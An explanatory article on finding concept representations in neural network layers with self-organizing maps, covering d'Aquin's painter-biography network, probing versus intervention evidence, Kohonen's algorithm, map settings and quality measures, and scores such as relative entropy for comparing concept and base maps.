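# Locating concepts in neural network layers with self-organizing maps

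## What it means to find a concept inside a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a text or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many simple computing units. Training automatically adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, using examples, so nobody decides what any particular unit should represent. People who study a trained network often want to find out. Locating a concept means determining whether the network represents it and, if so, at what stage of the computation. For example, a network that processes text about painters might represent which of them were women or which were French. The answers depend a good deal on what one counts as the concept being present.

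### From a biography to a list of numbers

*Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (d'Aquin, 2023), for example, uses a network that predicts from a painter's biography whether at least one major museum shows the painter's work. The biographies come from DBpedia, a public database of facts from Wikipedia. Of roughly 23,800 painters, 2,416 had work in a major museum, so d'Aquin balanced the data by drawing the same number at random from the rest. The network's predictions were correct for 72.6% of the painters set aside for testing, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

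The network has three layers before its output. The embedding layer replaces each word of the biography with a list of numbers. An LSTM layer (a design for reading sequences) goes through the words in order and updates a running list of numbers after each one. The third layer is fully connected. Each of its neurons multiplies the incoming numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the products, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final step turns the results into the museum guess.

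A neuron, then, is one computing unit that outputs one number, its activation. A layer is a group of neurons at the same stage of the computation, and the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is an activation vector. (The embedding and LSTM layers here produce a list for every word, which d'Aquin averages into one.)

We can picture the vector as a point. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and a hundred fix a point in a space that we can't draw but where we can still measure distances. Each layer has its own activation space, in which one biography is a point and the whole collection of painters is a cloud of points. Looking for a concept in a layer means looking for some trace of it in that cloud.

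### A concept as a labelled subset

A program needs examples to search for a concept, so in practice a concept is a labelled subset of the data. For d'Aquin's network, the concept "French painters" is 151 painters whom DBpedia lists as French. Artistic movements and categories such as "American Women Painters" are defined the same way. The network was trained only on the biographies and the museum answers, not on these labels.

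This is practical, but it leaves out part of what a concept is. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, draws on an old philosophical distinction between a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) and its meaning. A set of examples gives only part of the extension, and many meanings fit the same examples. Räz points out that where people see an airplane, an image network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Similarly, a layer that seems to single out French painters might be responding to biographies that mention Paris. The examples alone are not enough to distinguish the two, and the name "French painters" comes from the person who chose the examples.

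### Why a network encodes labels it never saw

A network can represent nationality even if nationality was never mentioned in its training. One reason is that recognising the property can be a useful intermediate step towards the task it was trained on. Räz cites an image network that learned to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, and in the process acquired neurons that respond to airplanes.

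A network can also encode a concept that doesn't help with its task. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to tell gender from face photographs in UTKFace, a collection of over 23,000 faces. They then used a second, small model to predict each person's race from the activation vectors of the network's last layer before the output. It was right 62.18% of the time, against 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost unrelated in the photographs (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the network could not have used race as a substitute for gender. When Song and Shmatikov trained the gender network on faces of a single race, the second model still identified race in photographs of four races about 61 to 62% of the time. Race could not have helped during that training, because it never varied. A likely explanation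 is that the general visual features that separate men's faces from women's also separate faces in other ways, and nothing in training removes this extra information.

According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the activation vectors of language networks such as BERT contain, under a mild assumption, exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing cannot add information, and these networks discard little. If a biography reveals that its subject was a woman, then in this strict sense the early layers very probably "contain" her gender. It is more informative to ask how easily the property can be read from a layer and whether anything later in the network depends on it.

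Researchers in this area often look for gender and ethnicity, mainly because they are concerned about bias. D'Aquin defines bias as the use of information that should not matter to a decision, and looks for gender and ethnicity inside a second network, which estimates a person's age from a photograph. Bias matters more in medicine, where language models now read text that states or hints at a patient's race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) notes that most studies of demographic bias compare only the outcomes for different groups. Song and Shmatikov were also concerned about privacy. Some systems run the first layers on a person's device and send only the activations to a server, and anyone who reads those activations may be able to infer things the person never meant to share.

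Researchers also look for concepts for less worrying reasons, such as debugging. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a technique that takes an image the network got wrong and finds which mixture of concepts, added to the activations, would have corrected the answer. Some researchers also hope to learn from the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chess or Go network that has learned solutions its developers did not anticipate.

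### One neuron or many

The simplest way for a network to represent a concept would be with a single neuron. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local when each thing has its own computing unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a layer has four neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), and has to distinguish four nationalities.

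| Nationality | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Italian | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Dutch | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Spanish | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the local code, the first neuron is enough to tell which painters are French. In the distributed code, that neuron is on for both French and Italian painters, so an observer who took it for a "French neuron" would be wrong half the time if the groups were equally large. The second neuron is on for French and Dutch painters, so the observer needs both neurons to tell who is French. Four on-off neurons can represent only four concepts in a local code, but they have sixteen possible patterns that a distributed code can use. Real activations are graded numbers, which allows still more patterns. Researchers use the term superposition for the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

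Much of the early work nonetheless studied neurons one at a time. According to the history by Barez and colleagues, Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn distributed representations in which individual neurons encode features a person can interpret. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualized what the units of AlexNet, an image network, had learned, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Karpathy and colleagues in 2015, and Li and colleagues in 2016, inspected text networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

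A later technique, network dissection, automated the search in image networks. It compares the region where a unit responds strongly with the region that people have marked as a head, for example, and scores the overlap. Lee and colleagues recount that Fong and colleagues then found that weighted combinations of units matched concepts better than single units did. Other researchers found neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars. *Tracing the Latent Threads* also reports that demographic information in language models is distributed across neurons. Some individual neurons may still match a single concept, but a search that examines neurons one at a time can miss a concept that the layer as a whole represents, so many methods use the entire activation vector.

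### Three things "the concept is in this layer" can mean

Someone who says that a layer contains the concept "French painters" may mean that examples of the concept lie close together in activation space, that one can predict the concept from the activations, or that the network uses the concept to produce its output. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

A concept's examples may lie together, meaning that the points for French painters, for instance, are more concentrated in some part of the space than the points for painters in general. A self-organizing map places every example on a grid where neighbouring positions stand for similar activation vectors, so a crowded region shows up as a dark patch. Clustering sorts the points into groups of near neighbours without using the labels, and a person can then check whether any group is mostly French. On d'Aquin's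 maps, the French painters gather towards one corner in the fully connected layer, while in the embedding layer they fall mostly where all painters fall. Supporting the claim that they lie together requires a comparison with the whole collection, and preferably also with random subsets of the same size, because 151 painters chosen at random will look patchy too. It does not require a trained classifier. *DirectProbe* (2021) argues for studying the geometry directly, because a classifier's success also depends on incidental choices in how it is trained.

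Probes are small supervised models that learn to predict a concept from activation vectors. The evidence for the concept is the probe's score on examples it was not trained on, compared with the score expected from guessing. This score depends heavily on the examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor who uses one probe to test one language model for gender information. The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scores 1.0 on matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on a realistic collection of texts where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a sample of a hundred sentences with sparser cues. A poor score may therefore result from a weak test rather than a lack of gender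 information in the model.

A concept can be predictable from a layer's numbers even when its examples do not lie close together, and the reverse is also possible. For example, biographies in a layer might differ mostly by period and length, while gender shifts the numbers slightly in one consistent direction. A probe could find that direction, but men and women would look thoroughly mixed on a map. In the reverse case, painters from Florence might sit close together in a region they share with hundreds of painters from elsewhere. They would stand out on a map, but guessing "Florence" for everyone in the region would usually be wrong.

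Neither kind of evidence shows that the network uses the concept. If museums favour French painters, French painters will gather in the last layer along with everyone else the network rates as likely to be in a museum, whether or not nationality affects the rating. This is why d'Aquin says only that a concept's prominence near the output could "possibly indicate" a connection with the decision. Testing for use requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations to see whether the output changes.

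Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran both probes and interventions on a network that counts black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches and keeps an activation vector for each patch at every layer. It output 2 for an image with two shapes and 1 when one of them was erased. Huang and Chang then copied the remaining shape's vector at a chosen layer from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, and ran the rest of the network. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the total count only weakly from such vectors. In the final layers, probes recovered the count more than 90% of the time, but copying the vector did not change the answer. Showing that a probe can recover information at a layer is therefore different from showing that the network uses it there. The experiment covered one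 small network on an artificial task, with 20 pairs of images, so it does not show how often such mismatches occur in larger models.

The same gap may exist for gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added an instruction to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, recovered the gender of the name with up to 71.7% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. The names had virtually no effect on the replies. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the name's gender but that this does not influence what it writes. They may well be right, but the evidence is limited. The paper attributes its results to GPT-4 unless it says otherwise, so the unaffected replies and the probed activations seem to come from two different models. The interventions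 also changed the style of the request, not the name. Settling the question would require swapping the name signal inside Llama and checking whether Llama's own replies change.

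## Collecting activations and training a map for each layer

To check whether a concept's examples lie close together in a layer, d'Aquin trains a self-organizing map on the layer's activation vectors. The map is a grid of cells, and each cell holds a prototype, a list of numbers as long as the layer's activation vectors. Training adjusts the prototypes until neighbouring cells hold similar ones. Each example is then assigned to its best-matching cell, the one whose prototype is closest to the example's activation vector. Shading each cell by its number of examples shows in two dimensions how the activation vectors are distributed.

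The method needs a trained network, a dataset and labels for the concepts of interest. The steps are:

1. Run every example through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and store the output of each layer.
2. Where a layer outputs a grid or a sequence, reduce the output to one activation vector per example.
3. Train a separate map on each layer's activation vectors, using the whole dataset.
4. Find the best-matching cell of every example and record the share of examples in each cell. This is the layer's base map.
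5. Do the same for the examples with a given label, such as French painters, without retraining. This is the concept map.

The labels aren't used until step 5, so a researcher can look up any number of concepts on the same maps instead of training a new probe for each one. Each layer needs its own map because the vectors differ in length from layer to layer, and the tenth number in one layer's vector is unrelated to the tenth number in the next layer's. For the same reason, a cell in one layer's map doesn't correspond to the cell in the same position on another layer's map.

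### Reducing each layer's output to one vector

A fully connected layer gives one vector per input. The painter network's embedding and LSTM layers give one vector per word, which d'Aquin averages. This works for texts of any length, but it dilutes each word's contribution in longer texts. If the word "Paris" contributes 1 to one component of the vector and the other words contribute nothing, the mean is 0.1 for a ten-word biography and 0.01 for a hundred-word one. Averaging also discards word order in the embedding layer, so "Monet taught Renoir" and "Renoir taught Monet" get the same vector. In an LSTM layer, the mean keeps some information about order because each word's vector depends on the words before it.

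D'Aquin and Klochko (2025), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning*, rebuilt the painter network on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and took only the vector of the first token. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.) In DistilBERT, the first token is a marker that opens every text. The classifier computes its answer from that position, so the vector there is a natural choice for studying the decision.

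The vector of the marker at the first position is a poor choice for the earliest layers. The marker is the same for every biography, so its vector in the embedding layer is too, and a map of that layer would put all the painters in one cell. Information about the painter reaches the first position only as later layers mix the positions together, so a concept that seems to appear halfway through the network may have been in the other tokens' vectors from the start.

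Activation vectors from image networks can be very large. D'Aquin's second network, which estimates age from a photograph, uses ResNet18, a standard image network. Its convolutional layers apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, so their output is a stack of grids, one for each detector. For a 224 × 224 image, the first of ResNet18's four stages outputs 64 grids of 56 × 56, which d'Aquin flattens into one long vector of 64 × 56 × 56 = 200,704 numbers. At four bytes per number, the vectors for 23,000 faces take up over 18 gigabytes. The prototypes of a 15 × 15 map for this stage contain about 45 million numbers, nearly four times the number of weights in ResNet18.

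Flattening also makes the vector depend on where a feature appears in the photograph. Suppose a detector responds to the corner of an eye, and four neighbouring positions in its grid give (1, 0, 0, 0) for one photograph. If the face were four pixels further to the right, they would give (0, 1, 0, 0), because neighbouring positions in the first stage are four pixels apart. The two vectors have no active position in common, so a map treats them as unrelated even though the detector found the same feature. Averaging over positions would give 0.25 both times and reduce the whole stage to 64 numbers, but it would discard the location of every feature. Flattening does less harm if the photographs are aligned so that the eyes always fall in the same place.

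The effect of the chosen reduction can therefore look like a difference between layers. ResNet18 itself averages over positions after its fourth stage, which turns 25,088 numbers into 512. This pooling adds no information, so if a concept looks much clearer or fainter on the pooled map than on the fourth stage's map, the difference must come from the averaging or from chance in training the maps.

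### Kohonen's algorithm

Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organizing map in 1982. He drew on models of biological neurons and on Alan Turing's theories of how living things take shape, according to *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion, 2025). Researchers often call the map's cells "neurons" for this reason, though they are unrelated to the neurons of the network under study.

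Most neural networks learn by correcting errors against known answers. A self-organizing map has no answers to learn from, and its cells compete for examples instead. Training starts with random prototypes, or with examples picked from the data, and then repeats the same few operations. It takes one activation vector X, finds the best-matching cell, and moves that cell's prototype part of the way towards X. It also moves the prototypes of nearby cells, usually by less. For a cell with prototype W, the new prototype is

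W′ = W + θ × α × (X − W)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The neighbourhood function θ is 1 for the best-matching cell and decreases for cells farther from it on the grid.

Suppose a map has three cells in a row, the example is X = (1, 0) and the learning rate is 0.5. The first cell is closest to X, at a distance of 0.28, and the other two are at 0.71 and 1.41. Here θ is 1 for the first cell, 0.5 for its neighbour and 0 for the third cell.

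| Cell | Prototype before | θ | Share of the way moved (θ × α) | Prototype after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.5 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | (0.625, 0.375) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |

If the next example is (0, 1), the third cell already matches it exactly and doesn't change. The middle cell is again the neighbour, and it moves the other way, to about (0.47, 0.53). Because it keeps getting pulled from both sides, its prototype ends up in between. Over thousands of steps, the same process across a whole grid makes neighbouring cells similar.

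The middle cell moved because of its place on the grid, regardless of its distance from X. This is how the algorithm imposes a flat layout on data that may not be flat.

The learning rate and the neighbourhood radius both shrink during training. At first each example moves a large part of the map, which settles the overall arrangement. Later only a few cells move, adjusting to details of the nearby data. The documentation for the Python library dbgsom describes a final phase with a fixed radius of around 0.1, so that practically only the best-matching cell moves. This brings the prototypes as close to the examples as possible.

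Updating after every example is slow, and the work is hard to run in parallel because each update depends on the one before. The batch version needs no learning rate and splits each pass into two phases. The first assigns every example to its best-matching cell. The second replaces each prototype with a weighted average of the examples in and around its cell, giving more weight to nearer cells. *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (2026) uses the batch version for an atlas of medical literature with 1.05 million cells.

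### Two published configurations

The map's settings affect what it can show. D'Aquin chose his settings after preliminary tests and did not set out to study their effects. The d'Aquin and Klochko study used a much smaller map, partly because it treated each cell as a possible feature to be named.

| Setting | d'Aquin (2023) | d'Aquin and Klochko (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 15 × 15 (225 cells) | 5 × 5 (25 cells) |
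| Distance | Cosine | Cosine |
| Neighbourhood function | Mexican hat | Linear |
| Starting radius | 8 | 4 |
| Passes through the data | Not stated | 5 |
| Starting learning rate | Not stated | 0.005 |
| Software | MiniSom | KSOM |

**Grid size.** A map with more cells can show smaller groups, but each cell has fewer examples. About 23,800 painters on 225 cells average 106 per cell, but the 151 French painters average less than one, so their concept map will look patchy. With 25 cells, there would be about six French painters per cell, but the map would show much less detail about where they are. MiniSom's documentation, reproduced with the code in cytoflow (a package for analysing measurements of biological cells), gives a rule of thumb: use five times the square root of the number of examples. For 23,800 painters, that is about 770 cells, or a 28 × 28 grid. Both published maps are smaller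 than this, which seems reasonable when the concepts are rare.

A map can also have three dimensions, but Guérin and colleagues warn that such maps are harder to read and need many more cells. A cube with 15 cells per side has 3,375 cells.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it compares their directions and ignores their lengths. For example, the distance between (1, 0) and (10, 0) is 0. This suits a layer where some inputs just produce stronger activity overall than others, but it misses any concept that the layer represents only by the strength of its activity.

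In layers that replace negative sums with zero, like the last one in the painter network, every neuron can output zero, which leaves the vector with no direction. The MiniSom code that cytoflow reproduces puts such a vector at distance 1 from every cell and breaks the tie by choosing the first cell in the grid. A dark corner there might be worth checking for such vectors before anyone names it.

**Neighbourhood function.** A linear neighbourhood function decreases in a straight line with distance from the best-matching cell. With a radius of 4, cells one, two and three steps away move 75%, 50% and 25% as strongly as the best-matching cell, and cells four steps away don't move.

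The Mexican hat, named after the shape of its graph, is more unusual. In MiniSom, a cell at grid distance r gets

θ = e^(−r²/2σ²) × (1 − r²/σ²)

where σ is the radius. With σ = 8, a cell four steps away gets 0.66 and a cell eight steps away gets 0. Beyond that θ is negative, so the update pushes the prototype away from the example. On a 15 × 15 grid, if the best-matching cell is in one corner, the next corner is 14 steps away and gets −0.45.

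In the worked example, changing the third cell's θ from 0 to −0.4 would move its prototype from (0, 1) to (−0.2, 1.2). This sharpens the contrast between distant parts of the map. It can also push prototypes into regions with no data, since a layer with no negative outputs can never produce −0.2. Cells with such prototypes may end up with no examples.

In *Effects of a Parametrized Neighborhood Family on the Quality of Self-Organizing Maps*, Cárdenas and Merényi (2026) varied only the shape of the neighbourhood and found trade-offs between measures of map quality, so probably no shape is best for everything.

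The starting neighbourhood radius matters less than how it shrinks. By default, the version of MiniSom in cytoflow reduces the radius to a third of its starting value, so a radius of 8 ends at about 2.7, and neighbouring cells still move together at the end of training. This produces a smooth map whose prototypes follow the data rather loosely.

In KSOM, the user sets the rate of decay. According to the library's page in the Python Package Index, PyPI's *KSOM*, the radius and learning rate shrink with every example, and a decay set too low for the size of the dataset leaves the radius almost unchanged and many cells empty.

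This makes copying settings risky, as the published ones illustrate. D'Aquin and Klochko give a decay of 0.000001 per batch of 128 examples for the learning rate and 0.00004 for the radius. They used the same settings for a second network, trained on close to 70,000 materials. Five passes through those data make about 2,700 batches. If both values shrink once per batch, the radius only falls from 4 to about 3.9. If both shrink once per example, as the library's page now describes, the learning rate reaches zero after 5,000 examples, early in the first pass. The library may have worked differently in 2025, or the code may set a minimum. Still, anyone copying these numbers should check how many cells the examples occupy.

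### Checking the quality of a map

A map's prototypes can lie far from the data or be badly arranged on the grid. *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (Forest, Azzag and colleagues, 2020) collects measures for both faults.

The quantization error is the average distance between an example and the prototype of its best-matching cell. A high error means that the prototypes describe the data poorly, perhaps because there are too few cells or training stopped too early. *Application of Visual Clustering Properties of Self Organizing Map* (2012), which uses maps to group factory machines and parts, notes that adding cells lowers the error and that a low error may be a sign of overfitting. For example, a map with one cell for each example could have an error of zero and be useless. Measuring the error on examples left out of the training would reveal overfitting.

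The topographic error detects folds in the map by measuring the share of examples whose best and second-best cells are not neighbours on the grid. For instance, three cells in a row might have the one-number prototypes 0, 10 and 1. An example at 0.4 matches the first cell best and the third second best, so it counts as an error because those cells are not adjacent. The quantization error does not detect this fold, since the example is only 0.4 from its best prototype. On a folded map, one compact group of painters can appear as two separate patches.

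Forest and colleagues reproduce an example in which a one-dimensional chain of cells has to cover a flat, two-dimensional strip. A chain that winds back and forth comes close to all the points, but it has a high topographic error. A straight chain has a low topographic error and a high quantization error. A third measure, the combined error, is lowest for a compromise between the two. It is the distance from an example to its best-matching prototype, plus the distances between prototypes along the shortest route over the grid to the second-best cell, which is long where the map has a fold.

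Activation vectors usually vary in many more than two ways, so some folding on a flat grid is almost inevitable.

The U-matrix shows the distances between the prototypes of neighbouring cells, which the base map does not show. Two cells can be adjacent on the grid even when their prototypes are far apart, because every cell must have neighbours. Without the U-matrix, a viewer could mistake a dark patch that spans such cells for a single group. In the three-cell example, the distances are 10 and 9, so the U-matrix would show that no neighbouring cells have similar prototypes.

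It also helps to count the empty cells. *torchsom* (2025), another software library, can plot all of these. It also plots both errors during training, which shows whether they have levelled off.

In the version of MiniSom in cytoflow, both error measures use Euclidean (straight-line) distance even for a map trained with cosine distance, so they can be misleading. Suppose an example is (1, 0) and two cells have the prototypes (10, 0) and (1, 1). The map assigns the example to the first cell, which is a perfect match by cosine distance, but the errors are calculated as if it belonged to the second, which is closer by Euclidean distance. *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* avoids this problem for maps trained with cosine distance by using the same distance to compute the quantization error when it compares programs.

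MiniSom also uses Euclidean distance for its U-matrix, and by default it adds up the distances from a cell to its neighbours. A corner cell has three neighbours and an inner cell has eight, so the corners can look deceptively smooth unless MiniSom is set to average the distances.

These errors depend on the scale of the activations and on how many ways they vary, and they are calculated without reference to any concept. The layer with the lowest error therefore does not necessarily represent concepts best.

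### What the grid adds to ordinary clustering

D'Aquin and Klochko point out that other clustering methods could have replaced self-organizing maps. The obvious alternative is k-means, which also represents the data by a chosen number of prototypes. It alternates between assigning each example to the nearest prototype and moving each prototype to the average of its examples. The batch version of the self-organizing map does the same if the neighbourhood shrinks to a single cell. Lee and Verleysen (2002) call methods that move one prototype at a time "winner takes all" and methods that also move others "winner takes most".

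K-means groups activations into clusters but doesn't arrange the clusters. If most French painters are in clusters 17, 80 and 143, the cluster numbers don't show whether these clusters are similar. On a self-organizing map, three adjacent cells would suggest one group that the grid happened to split, while three distant cells would suggest several kinds of French painters. The arrangement makes the maps easier to interpret by eye, but shuffling the cells would not change relative entropy, the score that d'Aquin computes from the maps.

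Because of this arrangement, the map can need more prototypes than k-means to describe the data equally well. In an example from Breuel's course notes, *The Self-Organizing Map Algorithm*, only about a third of the cells are strongly used, so the map needs around three times as many. He also notes that cells at the edge have fewer neighbours, and that unusual examples tend to end up there. One remedy is to join opposite edges, so that the map has no border.

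So k-means would be a sensible baseline for the score alone. If it gives a very different answer from the map with the same number of clusters, there is reason to doubt both.

Neural gas, which Thomas Martinetz and Klaus Schulten introduced in 1991, has no grid. For each example, it ranks all the prototypes by their distance from the example and moves the nearest most, with each later prototype moving less. If the prototypes are 0, 10 and 1, in grid order, and the example is 0.4, a self-organizing map would move the 10 along with the 0 because they are neighbors on the grid. Neural gas would pull the 1 more strongly than the 10 because the 1 is closer to the example. With no grid to fold, neural gas can follow the data more closely, but it doesn't produce a ready-made picture.

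Generative topographic mapping, which Christopher Bishop and two colleagues introduced in 1996, keeps the grid and adds a probability model. It assumes that each example came from a point on a flat grid, that a smooth function mapped this point into the high-dimensional space, and that random noise then shifted it a little. Fitting the model means finding the function and the amount of noise that make the observed data most probable. Because the function is smooth, neighbouring grid points stay neighbours in the data. The method needs no shrinking radius or learning rate. Each example gets a probability for every grid point instead of being assigned to a single cell, so an example on the border between two cells would count partly for each. The method's weakness is that it assumes a smooth sheet with simple noise describes the activations, which may well be false for a layer with thousands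 of neurons.

### Differences between training runs

Training a second map on the same activations generally gives a different result, because the starting prototypes are usually random and the order of the examples often is too. Some differences are harmless, such as a square map coming out rotated or mirrored. The French painters who gathered in the lower right corner of d'Aquin's map could be at the upper left in another run. A group may also stay together in one run and split in the next, which matters more.

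Fixing the random seed makes the map repeatable. So does starting from the two directions in which the data vary most, an option in MiniSom, if the order of the examples is also fixed. But a repeatable map isn't necessarily stable, because each run reproduces any features that arose by chance.

To test stability, a researcher can train perhaps twenty maps with different seeds and compare how they group the examples. Forest and colleagues describe measures that compare two groupings but ignore the names and positions of the groups, so rotating a map doesn't change the result. The Rand index is the share of example pairs that both runs put in the same cell or both runs separate.

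Suppose one run puts painters A and B in one cell and C and D in another, while a second run also puts A and B together but separates C and D. The runs agree on five of the six pairs, so the Rand index is 0.83. With many cells, the index is misleadingly high because most pairs are apart in any grouping. Two unrelated assignments to 225 equally full cells would agree on about 99% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. It is 0 when the agreement is what chance would produce and 1 when the groupings are identical. For the four painters, it is 0.57.

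Even the adjusted index is a bit too strict for comparing maps, because it counts a painter's move to the next cell the same as a move across the grid. A less strict test is to take many pairs of examples, measure how far apart their cells are in each run, and check whether pairs that are close in one map are close in the other.

The most useful test for locating concepts is to repeat the whole measurement. If French painters score higher in the last layer than in the embedding layer in all twenty runs, the ordering doesn't depend on one particular map. A single map isn't enough to establish the ordering if it changes from run to run. D'Aquin reports one set of scores without a spread across runs, so small differences between his layers or concepts deserve some caution. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of the painters would also measure the uncertainty that comes from the data, which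 is likely to be large for a concept with only a few dozen examples. Retraining the painter network would test whether another network trained for the same task arranges the painters in a similar way, which can't be tested by training more maps on the same network.

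## Scoring how strongly a layer represents a concept

Once a layer has a trained map, we can compare where a concept's examples fall on it with where all the examples fall. We can see a large difference by eye, but we need a number to compare dozens of concepts across several layers. D'Aquin tried four scores and chose relative entropy. It is probably the best of the four, though his test supports it only modestly. The raw scores of common and rare concepts also aren't comparable.

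### Filling the base map and the concept map

Both maps use the same trained grid, whose prototypes no longer change. Suppose a layer's grid has four cells and the data contain 1,000 painters, 100 of whom belong to the concept. A program counts how many painters match each cell best. If the counts are 400, 300, 200 and 100, dividing by 1,000 gives the base map, (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If the counts for the concept's painters alone are 10, 10, 20 and 60, dividing by 100 gives the concept map, (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6).

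A map trained only on the concept's painters wouldn't work because its prototypes would be different, so its fourth cell would represent a different kind of activation vector.

Dividing a cell's concept share by its base share shows how over-represented the concept is there. In the fourth cell, this ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The counts give the same ratio, since 60% of the cell's painters (60 of 100) belong to the concept, compared with 10% of painters overall.

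D'Aquin also tried filling the maps with the average distance between the examples and each prototype instead of counts. The results were similar or varied so little that they were hard to interpret, so he reports only the counts.

### The four scores

In the formulas below, b is a cell's share in the base map and c is its share in the concept map. The results are for the four-cell example.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
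|---|---|---|
| Inverse entropy | 1 / (−Σ c ln c) | 0.92 |
| Best F-measure | Highest F-measure of any single cell | 0.60 |
| Cosine distance | 1 − Σ cb / (√Σc² × √Σb²) | 0.52 |
| Relative entropy | Σ c ln(c / b) | 0.83 nats |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the concept map it is 0.23 + 0.23 + 0.32 + 0.31 = 1.09 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. D'Aquin takes the inverse so that a concentrated concept gets a high score.

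The score doesn't account for the base map. A large random sample of painters would be distributed much like the base map, whose inverse entropy is 0.78, so most of the 0.92 is unrelated to the concept. In a layer where all the painters map to a few cells, every concept would score high. The score also has no upper limit, because a concept that occupies a single cell has an entropy of zero.

The F-measure, which comes from research on search engines, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of a cell's painters who belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's painters who are in the cell. In the fourth cell both are 0.6, so the F-measure is also 0.6. The other cells score 0.04, 0.05 and 0.13.

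Because only the best cell counts, the score depends heavily on the size of the grid. If a finer map split the fourth cell into two, each with 50 painters, 30 of them from the concept, the best F-measure would fall to 0.40 even though the layer had not changed. Common concepts score especially low. On a 15 × 15 map with equally full cells, a concept covering half the data could not score above about 0.02, even if no cell mixed members with non-members.

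Cosine distance here compares the two maps rather than two activation vectors, using the angle between their lists of shares. Shares are never negative, so the distance always lies between 0 and 1. However, the fullest cells dominate it. Suppose a map has two cells, with base shares of 0.98 and 0.02 and concept shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The concept is ten times as common in the small cell as in the data overall, yet the cosine distance is only 0.03, while the relative entropy is 0.30.

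To calculate relative entropy, we take the logarithm of the ratio c / b in each cell and average it over the concept's examples. For the four cells, this gives 0.1 × ln 0.25 + 0.1 × ln 0.33 + 0.2 × ln 1 + 0.6 × ln 6 = −0.14 − 0.11 + 0 + 1.08 = 0.83. If the two maps were identical, every ratio would be 1 and the score would be 0. Splitting the fourth cell evenly in two leaves the score at 0.83, since the ratio is still 6 in both halves.

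The score depends on the direction of the comparison. Swapping the two maps would give 0.70 here, and infinity whenever some occupied cell contained none of the concept's examples, which happens very often with a rare concept. In the direction d'Aquin uses, the score stays finite because the base map includes the concept's own examples.

None of the four scores uses the arrangement of the cells, so they can't distinguish one compact group from several groups far apart. Forest and colleagues describe the class scatter index, which does use the arrangement. For each class, it finds the cells that contain at least one example and counts the separate patches they form, then averages the counts over the classes. French painters would count as one patch if they occupied three adjacent cells, and as three patches if those cells were far apart. A single stray painter can create a patch, so the index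 works better as a supplement than as the main score.

*SOM-CPC* (2022), which trains maps on time series, instead scores labelled maps by purity and normalised mutual information. Purity is the share of examples that carry the most common label in their cell. It is 92% in the four-cell example, but labelling every cell "not in the concept" would give 90%. As Forest and colleagues point out, purity is also easy to raise by adding cells, and it reaches 100% when every example has its own cell.

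### Choosing a score with the target classes

Nobody knows how strongly a given layer represents French painters, so these scores can't be checked against known values. D'Aquin instead assumed that the target classes, the ones the network learns to tell apart, should be better represented in layers closer to the output. For the painter network, these are painters with and without work in a major museum. A good score for these classes should therefore rise from layer to layer. He also required it to change consistently for the two classes and to have a range that makes comparison easy.

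Most scores rose towards the output, but inverse entropy, the best F-measure and cosine distance each changed very differently for the two classes. Only relative entropy rose consistently for both, and its values ranged from 0.039 to 0.52.

This consistency is to be expected when the two classes are equally large. The base map is then exactly halfway between their concept maps, so if one class is above the base map in a cell, the other is below it by the same amount. The average of the two relative entropies is in this case the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Nielsen, 2019) discusses. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. It reaches that value when the classes have no cells in common, and then both classes must score 0.69. When the classes barely differ, both must score close to 0. Between these extremes, the two scores can differ, but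 only by a limited amount.

The other three scores can differ even when a layer separates the classes perfectly. For example, one class might have all its examples in one cell, while an equally large class is spread evenly over four other cells.

| Score | Class in one cell | Class spread over four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse entropy | Infinite | 0.72 |
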